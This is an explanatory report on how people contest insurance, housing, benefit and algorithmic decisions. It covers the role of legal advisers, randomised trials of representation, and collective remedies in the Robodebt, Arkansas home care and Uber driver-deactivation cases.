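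Formal education doesn't seem to help much. 58% of college graduates found some aspect of their insurance difficult, compared with 51% of insured adults overall. Graduates may have more complicated plans, or be more aware of what they don't understand.

The results for age and income are also mixed. People on Medicare, most of whom are over 65, were the only group in which a majority knew they could appeal. About four in ten knew which government agency to contact, compared with three in ten people on Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and fewer than two in ten people with insurance through an employer. A likely reason is that a government agency runs Medicare and Medicaid, so people already know whom to ring. Poorer people may still appeal less often, for example because they have less free time or are less able to risk a debt, but these figures can't show whether they do.

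Illness may be the most harmful obstacle, because people who are ill face more refusals and are less able to fight them. Among people who saw a doctor or other provider more than ten times in a year, 27% had a claim denied, compared with 14% of those with fewer than three visits. Pollitz and colleagues warn that many of these patients may be too sick to argue their own case. Their survey didn't test this, but someone in the middle of chemotherapy probably has less energy for phone calls than a healthy person with a disputed bill.

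Some people are more likely than others to drop out at the early steps, and this also affects what outside help can achieve. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that free legal services and small claims courts might increase inequality, because they mainly help people who have already recognised a wrong and decided to pursue it. To help someone who hasn't realised that a decision was wrong, an adviser has to seek them out or notice the bad decision when they come in about something else.

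## What do advisers and advocates add, and does it change the outcome?

Advisers and advocates help at nearly every step where people would otherwise drop out. They notice when someone has grounds for a challenge, explain the decision in plain words, collect evidence, track deadlines and persuade people to carry on. Whether this changes the outcome depends on the setting. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomised trial in New York's housing court. The court ruled against 32% of tenants offered a lawyer and 52% of those not offered one. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reports a similar trial among people claiming unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. An offer of free representation made no clear difference to who won, and it delayed decisions by about two weeks. Judges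 made the decisions in both trials, so the results may not apply to automated decisions.

### What the work involves

Part of an adviser's job is to recognise a good case that the client has described badly. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a lawyer near Boston who represents people at risk of losing public housing. A tenant who goes to the hearing alone might only apologise and promise that it won't happen again. The lawyer would instead tell the housing authority that the client is in treatment for anxiety and depression, will have a new assessment and will ask a doctor about changing medication. This gives the authority a reason to believe that the problem won't recur. It may also support a legal defence, because a disabled tenant can ask for a "reasonable accommodation". Another lawyer said that authorities aren't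 supposed to insist on those exact words, but that people who don't use them may not get help.

Gathering evidence can take much longer. At the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, the student-run office that Greiner and Pattanayak studied, law students prepare for an unemployment hearing by copying the state's file on the case, which often shows what the former employer has alleged. They look for witnesses and rehearse the client's testimony. They also try to get the employer's own file, but they sometimes have the client ask for it because a letter from the students might remind the employer of the hearing and prompt it to bring a lawyer.

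In New York's housing court, the lawyers worked out how much rent the tenant really owed and negotiated time to pay it. They pressed the welfare agency when it had paid too little or sent the money to the wrong landlord. They also won rent reductions for tenants whose landlords had put off repairs. Seron and colleagues considered all of this extremely difficult for a tenant to do alone.

Many helpers are not lawyers. In health insurance, the doctor's office often matters most, because it can send medical evidence that the patient can't supply. Friends and relatives can also help in ways that professionals can't. One case manager near Boston, who helps people apply for housing and appeal refusals, looks for someone the client already trusts. That person may understand better than the client what is at stake and can explain why an appeal is worth making.

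### Land near Chennai and housing near Boston

Karusala and colleagues studied this kind of work in 2023 by speaking to 44 people, 29 near Chennai, India, and 15 near Boston. Twenty-six had applied for land or housing, eight were intermediaries and ten were officials or local leaders. People made the decisions in these services, but the researchers chose them because governments are starting to develop algorithms for similar ones, and they wanted to know what a challenge involves before governments introduce the software.

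The Indian applicants belonged to the Irula, one of the country's officially recognised tribal communities. They wanted a *patta*, a free land deed that a family needs before it can build a house. An application takes years. Applicants lose income when they travel to government offices, and officials may ask for bribes or claim the papers never arrived.

Coordinators from a local charity, who are Irula themselves, have developed ways to stop applications from disappearing. They tell families to keep a dated copy, and they ask the official to sign it at each follow-up visit. If the official still does nothing, they can use India's freedom of information law to find out where the application is. They also take petitions to the head of the district on Mondays, when lower-ranking officials have to be there, because an official who has ignored a family for months may act when a superior orders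 it.

When these methods fail, the charity's lawyer gets involved and can ask the state's high court to force a decision. Sometimes the possibility of going to court is enough to get one. One village leader had ignored repeated requests to connect families to the water supply, but set up a connection immediately after the lawyer got involved.

Near Boston, the housing authorities communicate better, but people still lose their place on the waiting list. They may wait for years, but they generally have ten days to answer a letter, and the authority removes those who don't reply. One woman checked on her application regularly for about a decade, then found on a visit that her name was gone. Staff told her to reapply. A case manager can watch for these letters, ask for more time if the client misses a deadline, and check what the authority asks for. In one case, staff had requested documents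 that the state's rules didn't require, and an undocumented immigrant who couldn't produce them might have been refused.

The researchers conclude that people need clear information about a decision to challenge it, but that information alone isn't enough. For example, a woman from El Salvador appealed with a case manager's help after the housing authority refused to give her priority, and she won. Afterwards she told the researchers, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." The explanation was useful because the case manager understood it and knew what to do with it. If the authority had sent it only to the woman, she probably wouldn't have appealed. Even after winning, she said she wouldn't appeal again, because she was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to bother anyone.

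Karusala and colleagues call this kind of help "accompaniment", a term from Paul Farmer, a doctor and anthropologist who worked on community health in Haiti and the United States. Farmer used it for medical care that lasts as long as the patient needs it and includes solidarity and practical support, such as money. The helper has to learn from the other person, who knows their own situation best, and stay until that person considers the task finished. By this standard, an adviser who drafts an appeal letter and then stops helping has done only part of the job.

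This support can matter even when the person cannot win. The woman who had checked her application for a decade also had a rental voucher, which the authority took away. She came to accept that she had no legal defence, but said that having an advocate beside her at the hearing would at least have let her keep her dignity.

The study also includes some evidence on retaliation, which surveys of insurance customers can't provide. Residents of one Indian village said a local leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they hadn't supported him in an election. The coordinators go with applicants to meetings and organise letters from several families at once, which presumably makes it harder to single anyone out.

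These interviews show what intermediaries do, but not how often their help works, because nobody counted how many applicants won with and without it. The researchers found many of the applicants through the charity, lawyers and case managers, so they will have heard less from people who managed alone or got no help. A charity worker interpreted for the Tamil speakers, who may have been reluctant to criticise the charity.

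### Where advocates get stuck when software is involved

Even experienced advocates struggle to challenge software. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024) draws on interviews with 13 public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer in American criminal courts, and four specialists who support them. The software in these cases produces evidence, such as a possible match between a suspect's face and a video still, but people still decide whether to arrest, charge and convict.

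A defender first has to find out that software played a part. Several of those interviewed believed that police had hidden their use of facial recognition, so that the defence learned only of an eyewitness who had picked out the suspect. In other cases the information was in the file but the defender didn't recognise it. A traditional DNA report gives the probability that a randomly chosen person would have the same genetic profile. When a sample contains DNA from several people, laboratories often use software that calculates a likelihood ratio instead:

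*P*(DNA evidence if it came from the defendant and two unknown people) ÷ *P*(DNA evidence if it came from three unknown people).

Both methods can produce a figure in the billions. A defender who doesn't know the difference may not realise that there is a program to question, or that its result depends on the laboratory's assumptions, such as how many people contributed to the sample.

The records that a defender needs may not exist. One specialist asked a software company for its bug reports and learned there were none. A defender said police had to keep only the first eight of the about 200 results that a facial recognition system returned. Where records do exist, companies often call them trade secrets, and some require the defence's experts to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing them. One agreement, read literally, required an expert who found a fault to get the company's permission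 before telling the court.

Prosecutors sometimes dropped the evidence or offered a plea deal after a judge allowed the defence to examine the software. This may be good for the client, but nobody then tests the software in court, and the next defendant's lawyer has to start again.

Defenders also have to persuade judges and jurors who tend to trust the technology. They depend on outside experts to tell them which documents to request, look for flaws and explain the findings in court. Suitable experts are hard to find, and most defence offices can't afford to employ any. Jin and Salehi didn't interview prosecutors, judges or software companies, who might describe the same cases differently.

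People who claim welfare benefits are often worse off, because many have no lawyer. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) describes their situation. It is a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates who fight benefit cuts made with the help of technology. American agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who qualifies for benefits and how many hours of home care a disabled person gets. Their notices are often so vague that neither the claimant nor an adviser can tell what they need to prove. The agency may refuse to release details of the system, and an expert who could analyse it may cost too much or need more time than the deadline allows.

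A claimant can usually ask for a hearing before a human official, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that these officials often defer to the software. Some have little choice, because the software has replaced the criteria they used to apply. Suppose a program sets a disabled man's hours of care from his answers to a questionnaire. An adviser can show that an answer is wrong. But if the answers are right and the hours are still too few, the adviser needs another standard for how much care the man should get, and the hearing officer may no longer have one.

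The report draws on a workshop and earlier research, and one of its publishers campaigns on the issue, so it is better evidence of what these obstacles are than of how common they are. Still, the obstacles closely resemble those public defenders described, even though criminal defendants have a constitutional right to a lawyer and benefits claimants usually don't.

### Why win rates can mislead

People with a lawyer usually win more often than people without one, but some or all of the difference can come from lawyers taking stronger cases. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people appealing against a refusal, half have strong cases and an 80% chance of winning, and half have weak cases and a 40% chance. Lawyers take on 200 of them, including 160 with strong cases, and have no effect on the outcomes. Their clients still win 72% of the time, compared with 57% for everyone else. A researcher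 who compared the two groups would credit the lawyers with 15 percentage points that came entirely from their choice of clients.

Clients also decide whether to seek help, and someone determined enough to find a lawyer is probably also better at collecting documents and turning up on time. Researchers can adjust for whatever the case files record, such as the type of claim, but the files rarely show how persistent a person is or how strong their evidence looked at the start. The bias can also go the other way, since a charity that takes only desperate cases may lose often and still do a lot of good.

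Greiner and Pattanayak found dozens of studies of legal representation in American civil cases but considered only two credible: a 1972 study of juvenile courts and the New York trial, both randomised. They stress that the other studies are untrustworthy, which doesn't mean their conclusions are wrong.

### Two trials with different results

A randomised trial deals with the problem by using chance to decide who is offered help. In 1993 and 1994, a paralegal in Manhattan's housing court approached poor tenants who were queuing to respond to a landlord's claim for unpaid rent. A legal aid lawyer checked that they faced eviction and that representation would help them, then opened a numbered envelope to find out whether the programme could offer them a lawyer. Half of the 268 tenants in the trial received an offer.

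The Massachusetts trial covered 207 people who phoned the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau between 2008 and 2010. An official had already ruled on their unemployment benefits, and a judge was going to hear the case afresh. About 62% were appealing a refusal, while the others were defending benefits the official had granted. The bureau offered to represent 78 callers and gave the other 129 the phone numbers of other legal services.

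| Result | With an offer | Without an offer |
|---|---|---|
| New York: judgment against the tenant | 32% | 52% |
| New York: tenant defaulted or failed to appear | 16% | 28% |
| New York: further motions after the judgment | 13% | 29% |
| New York: average time to the end of the case | 111 days | 82 days |
| Massachusetts: claimant won | 76% | 72% |
| Massachusetts: average time to the decision | 53 days | 37 days |

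The New York figures probably understate the effect of having a lawyer. Because of problems in the programme, only 56% of the tenants who were offered a lawyer got one, compared with 4% of the others. The paper's main comparison, 22% against 51%, puts the effect of a lawyer on judgments at 29 points. The simplest way to adjust for tenants who were offered a lawyer but didn't get one is to divide the 20-point difference between the groups by the 52-point difference in representation, which gives about 38 points.

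The effect was large even though most of the lawyers were volunteers from corporate firms with little or no experience of housing cases. But the programme had picked tenants it expected to help, so the average tenant might gain less. The court records also don't show which tenants eventually lost their homes, since some may have moved out before an eviction, or whether landlords obeyed orders to make repairs.

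In Massachusetts, the difference in wins, which was nearly five points before rounding, could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The delay is much more certain, and it did harm. The state had wrongly refused roughly a third of the bureau's clients, who would eventually win. Of these, the ones with an offer probably waited longer for money they needed while they were out of work.

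Greiner and Pattanayak suggest several reasons why the students' help made so little difference. The people who phoned the bureau may have been unusually capable. The judges may have helped claimants who came alone, and the issues may have been fairly simple. Some callers who weren't offered the students' help found representation elsewhere. Of all the callers without an offer, 72% won, which left limited room for improvement.

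Helpful judges can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in the New York trial were known for helping tenants without a lawyer, and representation still had a large effect. Whether the other side has a lawyer may matter more. Seron and colleagues cite a 1993 estimate that 98% of landlords in the city's housing court had a lawyer, compared with 12% of tenants. New York's housing law is also notoriously complicated.

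Yet housing cases don't always produce such results. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, randomised offers of full representation in a Massachusetts housing court and found no statistically significant evidence that the offers helped. But tenants without an offer could get help from a lawyer on the day of the hearing, so the trial compared an offer of full representation with access to limited help. In a second trial, in a Massachusetts district court, tenants offered full representation did better than those with limited help.

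Slides by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy describe how the two settings differed. In the district court, the legal aid office contacted tenants early and individually, and its lawyers fought hard. In the housing court, tenants arrived on the day and went straight into forceful mediation. With only two courts to compare, we can't tell which differences mattered, but early contact plausibly did.

### Help before the first decision

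Research on disability benefits suggests that help can achieve a lot before a decision. *Legal Representation in Disability Claims* (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand, 2022) studies applications to the US Social Security Administration, where officials decide who qualifies. Applicants can have a representative, usually a lawyer, from the start or only when they appeal.

*Legal Representation in Disability Claims* compares places and years in which disability law firms have larger or smaller shares of the appeals market. Where their share is larger, more people also have a representative for their first application. Comparing people with and without representatives directly could mean comparing strong cases with weak ones. The study was not a randomised trial, but its comparison is fair as long as the firms' market share is connected with who gets benefits only through representation. The results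 apply to people who would have a representative in one place or year but not in another, and may not hold for people with obviously strong or hopeless cases.

For these applicants, representation from the start raised the chance of an initial award by 23 percentage points and reduced the chance of an appeal by 60 points. Representation made no detectable difference to whether they eventually got benefits. People who would have won on appeal won at the first attempt instead, and the process took nearly a year less.

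The fall in appeals is much larger than the rise in early awards. Since people who get an award have little reason to appeal, about 37 points of the 60-point fall must come from applicants who were refused and did not appeal. Most of them would probably have lost, because otherwise the final number of awards would have fallen. Representatives therefore seem to help officials reach the right answer sooner and to talk people out of appeals that would fail. An organisation's appeal rate can fall when people have good advice, as well as when they have none.

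NBER, the American research organisation that published the paper, reports that representatives are especially effective for people with mental impairments. They often succeed by arguing that the client's condition is on an official list of conditions that qualify automatically. The Boston lawyers described the same skill of matching the facts to a category the decision-maker recognises. A quick answer also has some value for people who don't qualify. The Center for Retirement Research's *Attorneys Secure Disability Benefits Faster* points out that applicants stay out of work for months while they wait, which makes it harder to find a job afterwards.

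### The people who never appeal

None of these studies measures whether advice gets people to challenge a decision in the first place, which may be its most important effect. The callers in the Massachusetts trial had already contacted the bureau for help, and the New York tenants had already come to court and joined the queue. The studies therefore left out tenants who threw the landlord's papers away and unemployed people who assumed that the refusal was final.

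Advisers could make a much larger difference by persuading more people to appeal than by representing those who already do. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 72 win. If an offer of representation raised the success rate by about five percentage points, the difference found in the Massachusetts trial, about five more people would get their benefits. Suppose an adviser also contacts people who didn't appeal and persuades another 100 to try. Even if these cases are weaker and only half succeed, 50 more people get their benefits. A trial limited to the first 100 would miss those 50, so the adviser's work would appear to make little difference.

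Some indirect evidence suggests that advisers keep people from dropping out. In New York, the offer of a lawyer reduced the share of tenants who defaulted or didn't turn up from 28% to 16%. The Boston case managers described clients who didn't want to appeal until someone they trusted explained that they might otherwise have nowhere to live. But to measure the full effect, a trial would have to offer help to a random selection of everyone the organisation had refused, whether or not they had asked for it.

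How advisers find clients therefore matters as much as what they do for them. The Irula coordinators went from door to door and recorded which families lacked a land deed or other documents. This is feasible in a village, especially for members of the community. In the cities near Boston, lawyers relied mostly on referrals from other legal organisations, and case managers tried to reach people through schools and the housing court. The housing authority included details of legal services with its refusal letters, but people didn't necessarily contact them. Greiner and Pattanayak also suspected that some legal aid offices fail to reach the people who would benefit most, because an office that waits for calls tends to get them from people who are good at asking for help.

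### How scarce help is, and who pays for it

There isn't enough free legal help even for those who ask. In 2009, programmes funded by the Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money for civil legal aid in the United States, turned away one person for every one they helped, according to figures that Greiner and Pattanayak cite. A right to a lawyer doesn't guarantee much of the lawyer's time either. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload. In New Orleans, some defenders had to handle more than 19,000 minor cases in a year, which left about seven minutes per client. These figures are several years old, but they show how little time a public defender may have for investigating a piece of software.

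The money comes from several sources. The New York trial's programme had a grant from a state fund that collects the interest on lawyers' client accounts, and 17 law firms supplied volunteers, who still needed support from three staff lawyers and two paralegals. Legal aid offices also depend on donations and state budgets, and Greiner and Pattanayak noted in 2012 that all of these sources had recently shrunk.

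At the Harvard bureau, a caller's chance of being offered help depended on the academic calendar, not on the strength of the case. The chance was generally 50% or 75% at the start of term, because the students wanted more cases then. Later in the term it could drop to 25%, and for a few summer callers it was 15%.

Disability representatives are unusual in that their clients pay them, and only if they win. NBER's *Legal Representation in Social Security Disability Insurance Claims* explains that they received 25% of the benefits owed for the period before the award, up to $6,000. In 2019 their fees came to $1.2 billion. Hoynes and colleagues found that early representation speeds cases up, although many people suspect representatives of dragging them out because slower cases produce more back payments. This model can pay for a great deal of help, but only when winning brings in money that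 the representative can take a share of. It wouldn't work for a patient who needs a nursing home bed or a user who wants a deleted post restored.

When help is scarce, it is hard to decide who should get it. The New York programme planned to give some tenants a lawyer and others only advice or a paralegal's assistance, but staff abandoned the plan because they couldn't tell which cases needed a lawyer. The Harvard students rated each case after the first phone call on measures including its strength and how well the client could assist. These ratings didn't make the estimates of the offer's effect any more precise, which is weak evidence that a phone interview is a poor way to predict who needs representation. A housing official near Boston said most legal organisations concentrate on people about to lose their home, and fewer help those whose applications have failed.

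New York later expanded free representation through its Universal Access to Counsel programme, which offers lawyers in housing court to tenants with incomes of up to twice the federal poverty guideline. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* uses the programme's gradual introduction and court data from 2016 to 2019. It finds that tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to lose the right to their home, owed less after a judgment and faced fewer eviction warrants. This supports the earlier trial with much more recent evidence from a far larger programme.

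But help on this scale can also have costs that a small trial would miss. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) found that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years of the programme's introduction. A likely reason is that landlords expect evictions to take longer and cost more. Tenants who never go to court may therefore help pay, through higher rent, for protecting those who do.

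## How can one complaint change a whole system?

Winning an appeal usually gets one person a new decision but leaves the software behind the old one unchanged. To change the software, somebody has to show that many cases share the same fault and ask for a remedy that covers them all. A charity, union or law firm can do this through a test case, which is a lawsuit for one person that settles a question affecting many. It can also bring a collective complaint, which is a single complaint or claim on behalf of many people. Complaints by 171 French drivers led to a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber in August 2026, and lawsuits helped end an Australian scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from about 433,000 people. But such cases take years, and the drivers receive none of the Uber fine.

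### Why a successful appeal changes so little

A tribunal that hears an appeal can usually decide only that case. It can cancel a debt or restore an account, but it can't make the organisation reprogram its software, and in many legal systems its ruling doesn't bind later cases. The organisation may not have a financial reason to change either, because if very few people appeal, it can pay back those who win and keep what it has taken from the rest.

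An organisation can also give in to avoid a damaging ruling. If a company unlocks a driver's account as soon as the driver sues, the court may have nothing left to decide, and nobody examines the software. American prosecutors avoid similar scrutiny when they drop contested software evidence.

A single claimant can rarely do the work needed to change a whole system. Somebody has to notice that separate problems have the same cause, which is much easier for an office that hears from hundreds of people than for any one of them. The office then needs clients who will turn down a settlement that helps nobody else, and documents that show how the system works. It also has to decide where to bring the complaint. A data protection authority investigates at public expense and can order a company to stop, but it can't award compensation. A court can, but a lawsuit costs more and the claimants may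 lose.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process that became known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) describes how it worked. The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who didn't explain it well enough owed a debt, which the government could take from their benefits, tax refund or bank account.

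Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Averaging spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. She therefore looks as if she hid income and was overpaid benefits.

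The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, and government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income might not comply. The government went ahead anyway, demanding at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collecting about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. The tribunal rejected income averaging in at least 424 cases, according to a minister's answers in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, issued the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The government neither appealed against these decisions nor changed the scheme. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, later found that the department "felt free to reject the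 reasoning", The Canberra Times reports. Because the government did not appeal, the cases never reached the tribunal's second tier, where the rulings would have become public, and most people did not find out how often it was losing.

The department itself may not have paid much attention to the rulings. The manager of its appeals branch told the inquiry that she hadn't read the key 2017 decision, and that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). Losing also cost the government very little. The average debt was about A$4,100, so if the 424 debts were of average size, cancelling them cost about A$1.7 million, or 0.1% of what the government was demanding.

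The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, had a chance to stop the scheme in 2017. The office opened an investigation on its own initiative and drafted a passage on whether the scheme was legal, but left that passage out of the published report. According to The Canberra Times, the royal commission concluded that the report "did more harm than good", because the scheme's supporters could use it to deflect criticism.

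In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published findings on the scheme, including the Ombudsman's investigation of it (NACC, 2026). It found that a senior official had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading the Ombudsman, but it did not refer her to prosecutors because too little of the evidence was admissible, Canberra Daily reports. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the law require departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations. It also recommended that the tribunal publish important first-tier decisions and that the department bring them to senior officials' attention.

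### The lawsuits that ended Robodebt

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, received thousands of calls about Robodebt from 2016 onwards. Unlike the individual callers, it could therefore see the pattern and choose its clients. Its client Madeleine Masterton was the first person to challenge a Robodebt in the Federal Court. After she sued, the government recalculated her debt and withdrew it, which meant her case could end without a ruling on the scheme.

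A second client, Deanna Amato, had received a demand for A$2,754, according to SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case*. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, and the court ruled that it was. The same reasoning applied to every debt based only on averaging.

A law firm, Gordon Legal, had started a class action on 19 November 2019, the month the government abandoned the scheme, so it's hard to separate the effect of the class action from that of the Amato case. Advocates, journalists and politicians were also putting pressure on the government, and Victoria Legal Aid describes its lawsuits as a contribution to a national campaign. The Amato case got a court to say that averaging was unlawful, while the class action sought money for everyone the government had wrongly pursued.

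The first settlement, in June 2021, was worth about A$112 million on top of the debts the government repaid. Shared among the 381,000 people who had paid something, that would be less than A$300 each before legal costs. The claimants' lawyers had agreed to it without seeing many of the government's internal documents. Thousands of these became public only through the royal commission that a new government set up in 2022. They supported the more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility.

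Two members of the original class asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and Justice Beach approved the deal in June 2026. Up to A$475 million of this is compensation, including A$35 million for the company that funded the appeal. Up to A$13.5 million covers lawyers' costs, and up to A$60 million covers the cost of administering the payments.

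The New Daily (2025) put the government's total liability at nearly A$2.43 billion. That is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so almost three-quarters of it seems to be money the government had no right to demand.

People still had to register to get their share, originally by March 2026. Those who registered can choose between a fixed payment, which is A$1,750 for most people who paid back unlawful debts, and an individual assessment, which may pay much more but requires evidence of losses. The administrator expects to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the others by July 2028, thirteen years after the debt scheme began. Any money left over goes back to the government. So even a class action that covers everyone automatically can leave out people who miss a letter or no longer want to deal with the matter.

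### Home care in Arkansas

A much smaller case in the United States needed only a handful of clients. Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to recommend a number of hours. The state then switched to a formula. A nurse still asked the questions, but software used the answers to put each person in a category with a fixed number of hours, and the nurse couldn't change the result. The new system cut one woman with cerebral palsy from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

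Legal Aid of Arkansas began hearing the same story from many clients. One of its lawyers was Kevin De Liban, who later co-wrote the report on benefits software described in the previous section. The office first sued in federal court over the state's letters. In 2016 the judge agreed that the letters didn't adequately explain the cuts, but better letters would not have restored anyone's hours.

Legal Aid then sued in state court on behalf of seven clients, with a different argument. Arkansas law requires an agency to tell the public about a new rule and invite comments, and Legal Aid argued that the state had not done this properly for the formula. During the lawsuit, the lawyers also questioned the people who knew how the software worked, and learned that it had mishandled cerebral palsy and so had given some people too few hours.

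The court first protected the seven clients while the case continued. In May 2018 it struck down the rule, so the decision affected several thousand people in the programme. Legal Aid didn't have to prove that every allocation was wrong, which would have taken an expert assessment of each person.

This kind of win leaves the state free to try again. The judge had objected to how Arkansas adopted the formula but had not forbidden formulas, and in 2019 the state introduced a different assessment system. Most procedural victories would have the same weakness. They are easier to get than a ruling that the software is inaccurate, but also easier for the organisation to work around.

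### The complaint against Uber

Uber's drivers went to a regulator. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) explains that software monitored their driving and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. If the software flagged possible fraud, such as an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, it suspended the driver's account. A low rating could also lead to a suspension, and a persistently low one to permanent removal. The Dutch data protection authority found that no human took part in any of these decisions.

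Brahim Ben Ali, a driver in France, organised the complainants. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association, helped drivers obtain the data Uber held about them, and says its research showed that the deactivations were automated (*Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority*, 2026). The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, then took the complaints to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the collective complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021, while PersonalData.IO dates it to 2019.

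Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European office normally leads the investigation, so the CNIL passed the case to the Netherlands. According to Taylor Wessing, the Dutch authority began work in April 2021. It dealt with the several problems in the complaint one by one. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States without adequate protection. The third fine, for automated deactivations and for not telling drivers enough about them, brought the total to more than €1.1 billion.

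The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has appealed against the third fine and that no court has made a final decision. The company disputes both the facts and the amount. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's claims that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also says few drivers were affected, since it deactivated only 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

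The number of people affected matters because regulators must consider it when they set a fine under the GDPR. If only 126 people were affected, the fine would come to about €6.5 million per person. But Uber's figure covers only one of the five years and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have been far more common. The authority hasn't published its own count, so nobody outside the case can tell whether the true number is in the hundreds or the tens of thousands.

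The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine of €825 million is a little under half the maximum, which is 4% of turnover, or €1.78 billion. A fine based on the lost earnings of a few hundred drivers would be too small to worry a company of that size. But a court may still decide that €825 million is too much if Uber can prove that the suspensions were often short.

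### What the drivers gained

The drivers have received no compensation from the fine. If the fine survives the appeal, the money goes to the Dutch state (InternetUA's *У Нідерландах Uber оштрафували на €825 мільйонів за порушення прав водіїв*, 2026). PersonalData.IO is preparing a separate lawsuit to claim compensation.

Other drivers have gained more. The authority says Uber has stopped the violations, and its current policies reportedly include human review and a chance to contest a suspension (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). We can't be sure the complaint caused the change. Uber says it discontinued the old policies "years ago" (Vimal, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*), before the fine, but by then the investigation was under way and other drivers were suing in Amsterdam.

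LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024) explains that many of the French drivers also needed their data to argue before French labour tribunals that they were really employees. The first fine should have helped them get it, but LDH said they would have to wait until the authority had considered Uber's objections.

Individual drivers sometimes did better in court. In April 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers who had sued over their own accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). A driver who mainly wants to work again may be better off suing over their own account, even though this does less for everyone else.

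| | Robodebt | Arkansas | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much a machine decided | Software compared incomes and calculated debts; people had to disprove them | A nurse asked the questions; a formula set the hours | Software suspended accounts, according to the regulator |
| How long the practice lasted | July 2015 to November 2019 | 2016 to May 2018 | 2018 to 2022 |
| People reached | About 433,000 | Several thousand | Not published |
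| Money for them | Refunds, about A$112 million, and up to A$475 million more, less the funder's fee | None from the ruling | None so far |
| Who made it possible | Legal aid, a law firm, a litigation funder and a royal commission | A legal aid office and seven clients | A drivers' organiser, two associations and two regulators |

The Arkansas case was the quickest, probably because the lawyers needed a court to answer only one fairly narrow legal question. Compensation took longest because somebody had to work out what each person had lost.

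### Who can bring a case for many people?

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue for them, and to claim compensation on their behalf where national law allows it. Countries may let such bodies act without authorisation, but they don't have to. Where authorisation is required, someone first has to find people to give it. An advantage of complaining to a regulator is that its investigation can cover people who never complained, as it did with Uber.

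An Australian class action covers everyone who fits its description of the group unless they opt out. This suits a scheme like Robodebt, where many people didn't know that their debt was unlawful. An EU law allows representative actions for breaches of data protection rules, but it protects only consumers, and people driving for a living are not acting as consumers.

Dutch law lets a foundation sue on behalf of people with similar interests, whether or not they are consumers. Worker Info Exchange (WIE), a campaign group whose founder won an important case on Uber drivers' rights in the UK Supreme Court, is using this law to challenge how Uber sets pay and allocates trips. The claim relates to about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*. WIE is asking the court to stop the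 practices as well as award compensation. Uber rejects the allegations and says it does not adjust trip prices based on an individual driver's behaviour.

The evidence comes partly from access requests. One driver's trip records show very little about a pricing algorithm, but many drivers' records can show whether pay fell after it changed. WIE International says in a summary of its claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, that consultants at Oxera found lower hourly earnings for 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% earned less, and their average loss was £5,337.

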